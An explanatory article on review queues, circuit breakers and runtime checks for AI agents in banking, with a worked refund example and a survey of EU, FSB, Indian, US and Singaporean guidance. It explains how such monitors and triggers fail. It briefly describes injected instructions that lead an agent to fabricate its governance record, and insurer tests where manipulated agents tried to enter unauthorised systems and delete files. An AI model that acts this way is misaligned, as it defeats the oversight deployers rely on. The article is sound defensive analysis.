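# Human review queues and circuit breakers for AI systems in regulated industries

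## What review queues and circuit breakers do

Review queues and circuit breakers are two controls on deployed AI systems. A review queue is a list of actions the system has proposed but cannot carry out until a person decides on them, along with rules for their order, deadlines and release. A circuit breaker blocks or slows the system's further actions when they cross a set limit or when a person gives the order. Both controls matter most in banking, insurance, health care and other regulated industries, where a wrong action can harm someone's finances or health and the firm must answer to a regulator for it.

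These systems are mostly agents, meaning AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as paying a refund, rather than only producing text or scores. The organisation that uses an agent in its own work is the deployer, and the company that built it is the provider. Testing an agent beforehand is not enough, so some of the checking has to happen while it runs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives two reasons: developers build agents to work across many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and testing behaviour that runs over many steps takes far more resources than testing single answers.

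### One refund

A bank might use an AI agent to settle card disputes. A customer complains that a hotel charged her £84 after she had cancelled. The agent reads her claim, the card record and the hotel's reply, and proposes a refund of £84, but it cannot move money itself. Its proposal goes to a separate program, which sits between the agent and the payment system and checks each proposal against rules that the bank's staff wrote. The program is separate because the rules would do little to control the agent if it could rewrite or bypass them.

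Usually the software releases the refund. It refuses the refund if the proposal breaks a fixed rule, for instance because the amount exceeds the original charge or the money would go to a different card. It holds the refund if the case matches an escalation trigger, a stated condition that sends an action to a person, such as a third dispute from the same customer in a month. The held action waits in the queue until a reviewer approves it, corrects the amount or rejects it. This is human-in-the-loop review, in which a person must decide before the action takes effect.

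The circuit breaker works on the whole stream of refunds. It might add up everything the agent has paid out in the last ten minutes and compare the total with a limit. When the total crosses the limit, the breaker trips, meaning it starts blocking actions instead of letting them through. It may then block the £84 refund even if that refund is correct. A false trip is one with no real fault behind it, such as when the total jumps because an airline has collapsed and its passengers all claim at once.

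Operators can choose how much to stop. A scoped stop covers one tool, agent, customer group or model version, while a global stop, often called a "kill switch", covers every instance of the system in the organisation. Neither takes effect instantly, because refunds already on their way to the payment system may still go out. The time to halt runs from the order to stop until the last affected action ends. The agent also has to end up in a safe state, meaning one in which the stop itself does no harm. For example, if the agent halts after paying a customer but before closing her dispute, a clerk may pay her again. While the agent is stopped, a fallback (a manual or simpler process) has to do its work.

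The bank's agent proposes 1,200 refunds an hour over a ten-hour day, or 12,000 a day. The software holds 5% of them for review, or 60 an hour and 600 a day. Each of the five reviewers takes four minutes per refund and can decide 15 an hour, so the team can decide 75. The held refunds take up 240 of the team's 300 working minutes each hour. Whether that leaves enough slack depends on how unevenly the cases arrive. The other 1,140 proposals an hour, or nineteen a minute, go through the software without anyone reading them. Few of these break a fixed rule, and the arithmetic below treats them all as paid.

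### Where the two ideas come from

Banks had something like the review queue long before they had AI agents. For a large payment, one employee enters the details and a second approves them, so neither can move the money alone. Bankers call this dual control or the four-eyes principle, and it guards against theft as well as mistakes.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, extends the practice to agents in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a draft released for consultation in June 2026. For agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' funds, the draft suggests human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value. It also suggests restricting an agent's direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out the payment, and keeping an audit trail of the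 agent's actions.

The analogy with a second signature is weak in one respect, though. Someone who countersigns a colleague's payment knows roughly what mistakes colleagues make, often from having done the same job. It is much less clear that a reviewer can anticipate an agent's mistakes. The Board seems to have changed its view on this. Its draft proposed adapting human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version of October 2026 dropped the idea, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, and now warns firms that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

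The circuit breaker has more varied origins. The red button on a factory press lets anyone nearby stop the machine without working out what is wrong with it. Engineers also require that resetting the button does not by itself restart the machine. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too far too fast, a practice American exchanges adopted after the October 1987 crash to give people time to think.

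The term "circuit breaker" came to AI from software engineering, which borrowed it from the electrical device. *Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) describes the problem it solves in software. One program often has to call another across a network, and the second program may fail or hang, leaving callers waiting until a time limit runs out. If enough of them wait at once, they exhaust resources needed for other work, and the failure spreads from one system to the next. Michael Nygard popularised the remedy in his book *Release It*. A programmer wraps the risky call in a small piece of code that counts failures. In Fowler's definition, quoted in OpenTable's *Circuit Breakers and Application Resilience*, the breaker trips once the count reaches a threshold, and every later call immediately returns an error without reaching the failing service.

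A breaker for an agent uses the same mechanism but has to catch a different sort of fault. In Fowler's case, the service that receives the call is broken, so calls to it fail. When a dispute agent pays out too much, the payment system is working properly and reports success every time, so a breaker that counted only technical errors would miss the problem. The deployer has to find something else to measure, which makes this breaker harder to design than Fowler's.

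Researchers also use the term "circuit breakers" for a method of training language models that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. That method is unrelated to the control described here.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

People can oversee an agent without approving each action it takes. The Financial Stability Board's June draft lists six common forms of human oversight, and any of them could apply to the dispute agent.

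| Form of oversight | What people do | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve all decisions the AI makes | Reviewers read all 1,200 refunds an hour |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically, or only where necessary | Reviewers decide the 60 doubtful refunds an hour |
| AI-in-the-loop | Stay in control while AI supports the monitoring, for example by responding to automated alerts | A second model alerts a manager to an odd cluster of refunds |
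| Human-in-command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its guardrails | Managers cap the size of refunds and choose the agent's tools |
| Kill switch | Halt the AI or constrain it by degrees | A manager stops all refunds, or sends every one to a person |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's output | A customer who got no refund asks a person to look again |

When designing each form of control, the most useful question is what happens if the person does nothing. If a reviewer must approve a refund, the money stays in the bank until they do, so approval is safer against inattention but makes customers wait. Supervision is quicker because the money goes out unless a manager steps in, but it depends on somebody noticing a problem. Limits set in advance need no attention at the time, but managers set them without knowing anything about the case.

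Sources define "human-in-the-loop" differently. The Board reserves the term for approval of every decision, which it thinks might suit work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. Mitchell and colleagues use it for any arrangement in which people take part in a system's operation by giving feedback, checking output, making decisions or labelling data. They trace it to separate traditions in which the person has different roles: preventing accidents in aviation, authorising grave actions in the debate on autonomous weapons, and supplying data for further training in machine learning. A firm that says it keeps a human in the loop has therefore revealed little about what that person does. The term seems clearest when applied to individual actions, in which case the bank has human-in-the-loop review for 60 of its 1,200 refunds an hour.

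If a person had to approve every refund, 1,200 refunds at four minutes each would take eighty reviewers an hour of uninterrupted work. The quality of approvals may well fall as their number rises. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep clicking to let an agent continue stop paying close attention to what they approve. Their position paper deals mainly with users who oversee an agent while relying on it for their own work, whereas a paid reviewer at a bank has only the reviewing to do. Their point about volume still applies to that reviewer, because agents produce steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. The Board calls oversight meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of cases closed would arguably lack the incentive.

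Limits set in advance can stop actions that no reviewer would be quick enough to catch. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) recounts a case study from the Board's final report, in which tests at a large life insurer showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. If an agent has no permission to delete files, the attempt fails whether or not anyone is watching. But a limit that suits an agent when managers set it may not suit it months later. The final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), points out that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

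A firm can also switch from one form to another. The draft recommends triggers for doing so, based on performance or users' requests, so the bank could send every refund to a person for a day after a bad update. CNA reports that the final version goes further on approval. Under it, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and more intensive oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. These practices are voluntary.

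In these terms, a review queue is approval for a few selected actions. A circuit breaker is harder to classify because it can be triggered manually or automatically. It is the Board's kill switch when a manager triggers it, but when it trips automatically, the only human involvement is that somebody set the limit beforehand.

### Why each control needs the other

Suppose that after a software update, the agent starts refunding the whole charge when a customer disputes only part of it. The refunds go to the right card and never exceed the original charge, so the fixed rules don't block them. The customers have clean records, so their cases don't set off any escalation trigger. If a quarter of all disputes concern part of a charge, the bank now overpays 285 customers an hour, counting only released refunds.

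The queue catches some of these errors. The software holds 60 refunds an hour for other reasons, and about 15 of them will have the same fault, or three for each reviewer. A careful reviewer corrects all three but may well not suspect a wider problem, and the corrections don't affect refunds outside the queue. In the four minutes that one review takes, the agent pays another 76 refunds, of which 19 are too large.

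A breaker that tracks the total paid out every ten minutes has a better chance of catching this problem, because overpayment on this scale raises the total. About 47 wrong refunds would still go out in the first ten minutes, and if the overpayments were small, the total might stay under the limit for much longer. But the breaker would act on all the refunds at once, which a reviewer deciding cases one at a time cannot do.

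A single fraudulent claim for £900 would add 6% to the agent's payouts over ten minutes, which total about £15,200 if the average refund is £80. A breaker sensitive enough to trip on that rise would probably trip during many ordinary busy spells, stopping hundreds of honest refunds each time. A person who reads the claim may see that the receipt is forged. The bank therefore needs an escalation trigger that sends such a claim to the queue, and a reviewer with enough time to look at it.

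The two controls also affect each other's workload. A fault that matches the escalation triggers can flood the review queue. If the share of held refunds rose from 5% to 20%, 240 cases an hour would reach a team that can decide 75, and the backlog would grow by 165 an hour until someone stopped the agent or changed the triggers. Tripping the breaker also adds to the reviewers' work, because customers keep filing disputes while the agent is blocked. Up to 1,200 disputes can arrive in an hour, and at that rate the five reviewers could settle one in sixteen.

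## What regulators require

Very little AI-specific law would require the bank to put a review queue or a circuit breaker on its dispute agent. The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on human oversight and on stopping a system, but they apply to listed high-risk uses, which probably don't include card refunds. Financial authorities have addressed agents more directly, though mostly in guidance that firms may adapt. The bank should still read all of that guidance, because its supervisors will have read it and the bank would find it hard to justify ignoring it if the agent overpaid thousands of customers.

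### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, applies directly in every member state. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In finance, these include systems that judge a person's creditworthiness and those that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The requirement would probably apply if the bank let its agent decide credit limits as well as refunds.

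Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The amendments did not change the substance of the oversight rule. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, marks no passage as amended.

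Article 14 mainly applies to the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider builds some of them into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. A stop button would normally be built in, while a review queue depends on the deployer's staff. A bank that builds a high-risk system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

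Article 14(4) lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Although the dispute agent is probably outside the Act, it can illustrate what each item would mean in practice:

- (a) They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. A reviewer at the bank would need to know, for instance, that the agent struggles with claims about part of a charge. Somebody would also need a view of the whole stream of refunds.
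- (b) They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act mentions this particularly for systems that inform or recommend human decisions, which is what the agent does for the 60 held refunds an hour. But the Act sets no minimum catch rate (the share of wrong actions sent to reviewers that they reject or correct). A bank could arguably satisfy the wording with a training course, even if its reviewers went on approving nearly everything.
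- (c) They must be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available. If the agent attaches a confidence of 90% to a refund, the reviewer has to know whether nine in ten such refunds really turn out to be correct.
- (d) They must be able to decide, in any situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Overriding is easy while a refund sits in the queue. Reversing one that has gone out means taking money back from a customer who may have spent it.
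- (e) They must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This is the nearest the Act comes to a circuit breaker. It specifies no time to halt, and a manual button appears to be enough, so a breaker that trips automatically would be the firm's own choice.

All five items describe what people must be able to do, so the Act does not generally require a review queue. A system that acts immediately and lets people override it afterwards could arguably comply, as long as the deployer's staff understand it and can reverse its decisions and stop it.

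The EU AI Act requires something very like a human review queue for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that picks out a wanted person in a crowd. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Banks use the same kind of check, which they call dual control. The word "separately" seems important, since a second person who merely notes that a colleague has agreed adds little. EU or national law can waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two checks disproportionate. Authorities in those fields are probably the most likely to want such systems, so the waiver could cover a large share of cases.

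Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The Act sets no ratio of reviewers to actions, and deployers are free to organise their own staff. Even so, a reviewer who has the authority to reject a refund but only ten seconds to read it would arguably lack the necessary support.

The provider of a high-risk system must supply a means of stopping it, and Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider and the authorities. A large firm that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

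Much depends on how supervisors interpret "effectively overseen". European standards bodies are meant to spell this out, but their standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still under development in December 2025. A non-binding guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives an early interpretation. It came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies tried out compliance with the Act.

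AESIA derives two conditions from Article 14. A person must be present at some point in the process that the AI system is part of, and the design must let people interpret the system's reasoning and results. The first condition is arguably stricter than the Act, which requires only that people be *able* to oversee the system. But the agency does not want a person involved in every decision, which it calls impossible or undesirable in many cases. It suggests that the less closely people can oversee a system, the more demanding its other checks and governance need to be. On that reading, the bank would need to point to its testing, fixed rules and monitoring to justify the 1,140 refunds an hour that nobody reviews.

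The guide illustrates the need for oversight with a smart insulin pump. A fault in the device produces a wrong blood reading, the AI system proposes an unsuitable dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient takes it. In the agency's view, medical control has then passed entirely to a system that makes errors. However, a doctor who saw only the faulty reading and the proposed dose might well approve the dose, because it would fit the reading. Reviewers can catch this kind of error only if they have another source of information, such as an earlier reading or the patient's symptoms.

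### The Financial Stability Board's final guidance

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. It deals with AI agents much more directly than the AI Act does, but the Board's decisions create no legal rights or obligations. The Board also noted in its June draft that following the practices does not exempt a firm from local law. According to DIGIT, the final report remains a flexible framework. Large institutions, and those that use AI in critical functions, may need more extensive safeguards than small firms with low-risk uses.

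Human oversight is the tenth of the twelve practices. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final version, says the intensity of oversight should depend on five factors: the use's importance, risk, autonomy and complexity, and how well people can explain what the AI does. The June draft already had these five factors, and the final version adds advice on using risk to decide when human approval is needed.

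The five factors give a mixed result for the dispute agent. Each refund is small, and the bank can describe the task in a sentence. But the agent handles customers' money with little supervision, and nobody can fully explain why a language model classified one claim as honest and another as doubtful. The bank would have to set written conditions in advance, such as an amount above which a refund always waits for approval, so that a manager facing a long queue cannot informally decide that approval is unnecessary. The guidance doesn't specify whether holding 5% of refunds is enough.

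CNA reports that the Board strengthened its advice on agents because of the comments it received, the distinct risks and controls that agents involve, and growing interest among financial institutions. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of respondents in the financial sector reported active adoption of agents. Of all respondents, 29% were still running pilots and 23% were scaling up or transforming their work. Many firms could therefore still build in approval triggers from the start.

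The Board's decision to drop the phrase "synthetic employees" also affects how a bank might set its triggers. Managers often give human employees more freedom as they prove themselves. If a clerk has handled 500 refunds correctly, her manager stops checking every case because she will probably handle the next one correctly too. A good record is weaker evidence for an agent, because an update or a new tool may have changed the system since. If the bank relaxes its triggers because of good results, it should probably tighten them again after each significant change to the agent.

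### India's draft and final guidance

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), took a much firmer initial position on stopping AI systems. It published a draft on model risk (the risk of harm from relying on a faulty model or misusing a sound one) on 24 June 2026 and took comments until 24 July. The draft's central demand, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’*, is that banks and other regulated firms be able to override, suspend or deactivate any AI model instantly if its outputs are harmful or wrong. In the draft, the RBI also told banks to guard against automation bias and required a board committee to approve any high-risk model before use.

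The draft would have let customers switch from an AI system to a person at any stage. Express Computer's *RBI's draft guidelines push banks toward AI kill switches and board oversight* (2026) calls for a "seamless" handover to human staff. Such a right can require many more staff. If one in twenty of the example bank's customers asked for a person, the review team would get 60 cases an hour on top of its current 60, and it can decide only 75. A bank that staffed only for its review queue could not keep up with these requests.

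The Reserve Bank's final guidance, issued on 3 December 2026, is much less firm. According to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*, the text is "in the nature of Guidance" and sets no deadline for implementation. Some respondents had asked for uniform standards on kill switches and human oversight, but the Reserve Bank declined to write them. Instead, each firm's board must approve a policy suited to the firm's size, its operations and the risk of its models. It is unclear whether a bank must still be able to shut down every model instantly or need only consider how it would stop one.

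The guidance is more definite about agents. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports additional requirements for models that generate content or can independently use tools and carry out actions. Firms must provide human oversight for these models, verify their outputs, and address their limited explainability and the variation in their outputs. The dispute agent would clearly be one of these models. A bank that bought the agent from a vendor would remain accountable for its results, even if the vendor refused to reveal how it worked. In that case, the bank could test the agent's outputs against preset benchmarks or check how stable they are.

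The Reserve Bank's new definition of "model" may affect both controls. It excludes deterministic, rule-based systems that do not rely on statistical, economic, financial or analytical techniques. The separate program that checks the agent's proposals against written rules would probably be excluded, even though the bank depends on it to prevent wrong payments. According to Mint, firms must still apply "appropriate risk management and governance processes" to excluded systems that are material to their business, which the checking program surely is. A breaker whose limit came from a statistical analysis of past payouts might still count as a model. The bank would be wise to document both controls as carefully as it documents the agent.

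The guidance also allows firms, in exceptional circumstances, to deploy a model before validating it, subject to controls and approvals. The firm would then have to rely on the review queue and the breaker to catch many of the errors that testing normally finds before deployment. The bank could reasonably hold far more than 5% of refunds for review until the validation was complete.

### The United States

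American bank supervisors first issued detailed guidance on model risk in 2011, advising banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge its assumptions and results. The federal banking agencies issued a revised version on 17 April 2026, which appears to exclude generative and agentic AI. If so, it would cover a conventional statistical model that flags suspicious claims, but not an agent that acts on them. The bank would still have a general duty to manage the agent's risks soundly, but it would have no model-risk guidance written for agents and might reasonably borrow from the Financial Stability Board's practices.

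American law on medical software approaches human review from another direction. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, and so escapes regulation as one by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software has to meet four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
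- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables that professional to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software when deciding on a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

These criteria come from the statute, though the FDA revised its guidance on them in January 2026. To meet the fourth criterion, a developer would need to show the clinician the basis for a recommendation, such as the patient data and medical evidence behind it. A program that recommends a drug with only a score to support the recommendation would have difficulty meeting this criterion.

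This test resembles Article 14 in that it concerns whether a clinician *can* review the recommendation, so software could pass even in a hospital where doctors accept every suggestion unread. Unlike a breach of Article 14, failing the American test is not unlawful. Software that fails becomes a medical device if it otherwise fits the definition, and its developer may then need FDA clearance or approval. An agent that ordered a drug itself would also fall outside the exemption, which covers only recommendations to a professional.

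### How specific should the rules be?

Firms and their critics disagree about whether regulators should prescribe controls in more detail. The main industry case comes from the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms in Europe, Asia and North America. In its response to the Financial Stability Board's June draft, GFMA supported the draft's practices in general but opposed wording that might require human oversight for every use of AI. It argued that, for low-risk and internal uses, automated controls, alerts, comparison with other models and independent testing may work as well as manual review and are easier for firms to sustain.

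The June draft gave this argument some support. It acknowledged that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. The same article describes a bank that put human approval at a more manageable point. An agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and the bank's analysts approve each rule before it takes effect, but nobody has to approve each transaction the rule later affects. The system has helped write or update three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. The fall may have had other causes, and it doesn't show how many bad rules the analysts caught. But the case shows that a regulator who required approval of every transaction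 would have ruled out a sensible arrangement.

GFMA also worries about fragmentation. Its members already face different definitions of AI across jurisdictions, and a global bank needs controls that it can apply in all of them. The major AI providers also have incompatible safety controls and logs, so a bank that uses agents from three providers may have to build its monitoring three times. Detailed national rules on kill switches could multiply this work. India's final guidance partly addresses the problem by letting foreign banks rely on group-wide policies if these are at least as strict as the Reserve Bank's.

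Banks often lack information about the models they buy and the bargaining power to demand it, so detailed standards might require things of them that only the provider could deliver. This seems a fair objection to some rules on explaining or validating a model. It applies much less to the controls around the agent, because the bank runs its own review queue and can cut off the agent's access to the bank's payment system without the provider's help.

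*Stephen T independent response*, an individual submission to the same consultation, praised the Board's proportionate approach but asked for five more specific rules for agents, each of which would turn "an aspiration into an examinable control". The first was tested deactivation. The submission argued that because the draft conceded that overriding or repairing an agent's actions can be difficult or impossible, the final text should address this directly for material or high-risk uses. An examiner can more easily judge whether a bank can stop its agent during a test than whether it has kept a general promise of effective oversight.

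Another individual respondent, Shankar S, objected in *Shankar S independent response* to the draft's examples of when people should step in. In one, a person intervenes when the AI's output has a low confidence score, and in another, staff are alerted only when software detects frustration in a customer's messages. He pointed out that such oversight is not independent of the system it oversees, and that independence matters more as systems become more autonomous. The worry is justified, because an agent that misinterprets partial claims may give its overpayments high confidence scores, and overpaid customers rarely express frustration. The Board's later advice to base triggers on risk may help, but a risk-based trigger can still depend on the agent's own assessment of the risk.

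These positions largely concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. GFMA asks for lighter treatment mainly for internal and low-risk uses, and it accepts that uses affecting customers deserve more documentation, validation and attention from senior managers. The dispute agent affects customers constantly. The association's objection to prescribed review is strong, since the right amount depends on how often the agent errs, how much harm an error does and how good the reviewers are, and a regulator knows none of these in advance. A rule on stopping requires much less of this knowledge. It could require a firm to show that it can halt a consequential agent within a stated time, but let the firm choose the method. EU rules for algorithmic trading already require firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. Prescribing stops seems easier to justify than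 prescribing review, and the Reserve Bank may have conceded too much by declining to set any common standard for stops.

The table groups the texts by legal force. The Indian guidance is the hardest to classify because it is flexible in form but comes from an authority that supervises the firms it addresses.

| Text | Force and date | Addressed to | Main content on review and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
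| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding law; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mainly providers of high-risk systems | People must be able to monitor, override and stop the system; two people must confirm a remote biometric match |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Binding law; same dates | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent, trained staff with authority and support; suspension if the system may present a risk |
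| US Cures Act test for clinical software | Binding law since 2016 | Mainly software developers | To escape regulation as a device, software must let a professional review the basis of its recommendations |
| Financial Stability Board draft | Draft of June 2026, now superseded | Financial institutions | Approval of payments above a threshold; agents as "synthetic employees" |
| Reserve Bank of India draft | Draft of 24 June 2026, now superseded | Banks and other regulated firms in India | Instant override or shutdown of any AI model; customers may switch to a person |
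| Financial Stability Board final practices | Voluntary; 15 October 2026 | Financial institutions | Risk-based triggers for approval; more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses |
| Reserve Bank of India final guidance | Guidance with no implementation date; 3 December 2026 | Banks and other regulated firms in India | Human oversight and output checks for agents; no uniform standard for kill switches |
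| US model-risk guidance | Guidance; 17 April 2026 | Banks | Appears to exclude generative and agentic AI |
| AESIA guide to Article 14 | Non-binding; revised 10 December 2025 | Providers and deployers in Spain | A person present at some point in the process; more checks where oversight is weaker |

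## Choosing which actions go to a person

Regulators have mostly left firms to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's approval. The bank therefore has to write conditions that software can apply to 1,200 proposals an hour, without knowing in advance which proposals will be wrong.

### The check before payment

On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a fairly concrete design for this step in a white paper called *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names eight companies that developed it with MAS: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. "Runtime" here means the moment when an agent tries to act. The agents may start payments, submit trading orders, approve credit or settle insurance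 claims, according to Fintech News Singapore.

Banks already test models before deployment and audit them afterwards, but neither stops an agent while it is making a wrong payment. SAFR addresses that gap, as well as the way systems hand cases to people. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) reports from the white paper that this handoff is often an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no audit record.

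Under SAFR, an agent that wants to act must first submit a structured record, the "governance envelope", of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. For the £84 hotel refund, the envelope would hold the amount and the card number, the reason (the customer cancelled in time), and the claim, card record and hotel's reply. Four components then handle it, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes:

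- Agent identity matches the proposal to a registered agent before any other check. A proposal from a forgotten test copy of the dispute agent would stop here.
- The controls repository is the bank's rulebook. Its rules can come from regulation, the bank's own policies, the terms of a product or a customer's instructions.
- The disposition engine checks the proposal against the relevant rules and chooses an outcome.
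- The audit log records every decision in a form that nobody can later alter without leaving a trace.

The disposition engine can deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which means letting it go ahead but flagging it for monitoring. The bank's program, as described so far, has no "observe" option. Observing suits small refunds that the bank could recover and wants to learn from, since the customer doesn't have to wait, but it is a poor choice for anything irreversible.

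Ordinary code can reliably check whether a refund exceeds the original charge, because that takes only arithmetic, but deciding whether the evidence supports the customer's story takes judgement. If the bank gives that decision to a second language model, both models may misread the same receipt in the same way. It therefore makes sense to check as much as possible with ordinary code and to treat a second model's approval as weak evidence.

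The envelope can also be false. As Boksic notes, the white paper acknowledges that an attacker could make an agent submit a fabricated but consistent account of its work. For example, someone might hide instructions in the hotel's reply so that the agent reports a cancellation check it never made. Boksic proposes comparing the envelope with an independent record of the agent's calls to other systems. His company sells software that produces such records, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it. The bank's program should look up the original charge itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

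According to Fintech News Singapore, a bank can install the check by building the agent to produce a governance record before each action, or by placing a gateway in front of its other systems to intercept the agent's calls. A gateway is harder to bypass, but a request to pay £84 reveals little about why the agent made it. The bank would probably want both, with the gateway refusing any request that arrives without a record.

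Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a legal commentary, compares the checkpoint to four-eyes approval at machine speed, with code in place of the second person. The comparison is too generous because code, unlike a second person, cannot notice something odd that nobody thought to write a rule about. The design therefore still needs a way to escalate.

SAFR is not binding. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisors' expectations, and it does not anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum nevertheless advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because earlier Singaporean frameworks for AI in finance also began as voluntary work with industry. This is a reasonable forecast. MAS told parliament in August that its broader guidelines on AI risk, which it was still finalising, cover agents. By October it had also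 released an open-source version of SAFR for firms to experiment with (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*). Mastercard, Visa, Manulife and others contributed use cases to the SAFR paper. These suggest that firms can build such a check, but they are weak evidence that it sends the right actions to people.

### Triggers and how they fail

Boksic lists five factors that SAFR's disposition engine uses: whether the action is reversible, how much money is involved, how severely it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is in regulatory terms, and how new or abnormal it is. The bank still has to turn each into a test that software can run.

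Fixed limits are the easiest to write and to explain to an examiner. Suppose the bank holds every refund above £500. A large refund can still get through if it is split into small ones. Fraudsters do this deliberately, but it can also happen without any dishonesty. For example, if a hotel bill lists three nights at £300 each, the agent may refund each night separately and pay out £900 without anyone reading the claim. The usual solution is to apply the limit to running totals for each customer and each merchant over several days. Even then, fifty accounts claiming £80 each would take £4,000 without any customer coming near the limit, and the bank would need to spot that they shared a device or a merchant.

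A limit can also depend on who gets the money. If the bank let its agent pay into a bank account when a customer's card had closed, it would be sensible to hold the first payment to any new account for review, because a thief who takes over a customer's profile will want to redirect the money. But most new accounts will be legitimate, and the trigger won't stop a thief who already controls an account the bank knows.

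Irreversibility is a good reason for review, but it is hard to define. A bank can reverse a refund in its records and still fail to get the money back. Refusing a refund can also be hard to undo fully. The bank can pay the customer later, but card schemes set deadlines for reclaiming money from a merchant, so if the bank corrects a refusal too late, it may have to cover the refund itself.

Sending low-confidence actions to reviewers is meant to catch the hard cases. This depends on calibration, meaning that the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Many models are not well calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks it tested were typically overconfident, and that rescaling their outputs by a single number, fitted on separate data, corrected much of the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023)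 showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy well on a multiple-choice test before the final stages of training, and less well afterwards. Newer models may behave differently, so the bank has to measure its own agent's calibration on its own disputes, and repeat the measurement after every update.

Even a well-calibrated agent can report confidence that doesn't help the bank choose which refunds to hold. An agent that is wrong on 2% of refunds and reports 98% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the wrong refunds from the right ones. More dangerously, good average calibration can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose that three-quarters of the refunds with a stated confidence of 95% concern a whole charge and are right 99% of the time, while the rest concern part of a charge and are right only 83% of the time. The average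 is exactly 95%, so the agent passes a calibration test. A trigger set at 90% would send none of the partial claims to a person, although about one in six is wrong. The bank can find such gaps by testing calibration separately for each kind of dispute, but only if someone thinks of the right kinds.

Triggers for unusual behaviour use software to compare each proposal with a baseline of normal activity, such as the typical refund for that merchant or the usual number of steps the agent takes. They don't depend on the agent's self-assessment. Boksic points out that a firm needs a record of normal behaviour to make this comparison.

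Even with a good baseline, most alerts about rare events will be false. Suppose one refund in 1,000 is fraudulent, or 12 a day. A detector that flags 80% of the fraudulent refunds and only 1% of the honest ones would flag about 10 frauds and 120 honest refunds. Reviewers would read about 13 cases for each fraud flagged. The detector may also miss faults that affect many cases at once. If the agent begins to overpay every partial claim, overpayments soon become normal in the data, especially if the software keeps updating its baseline from recent refunds.

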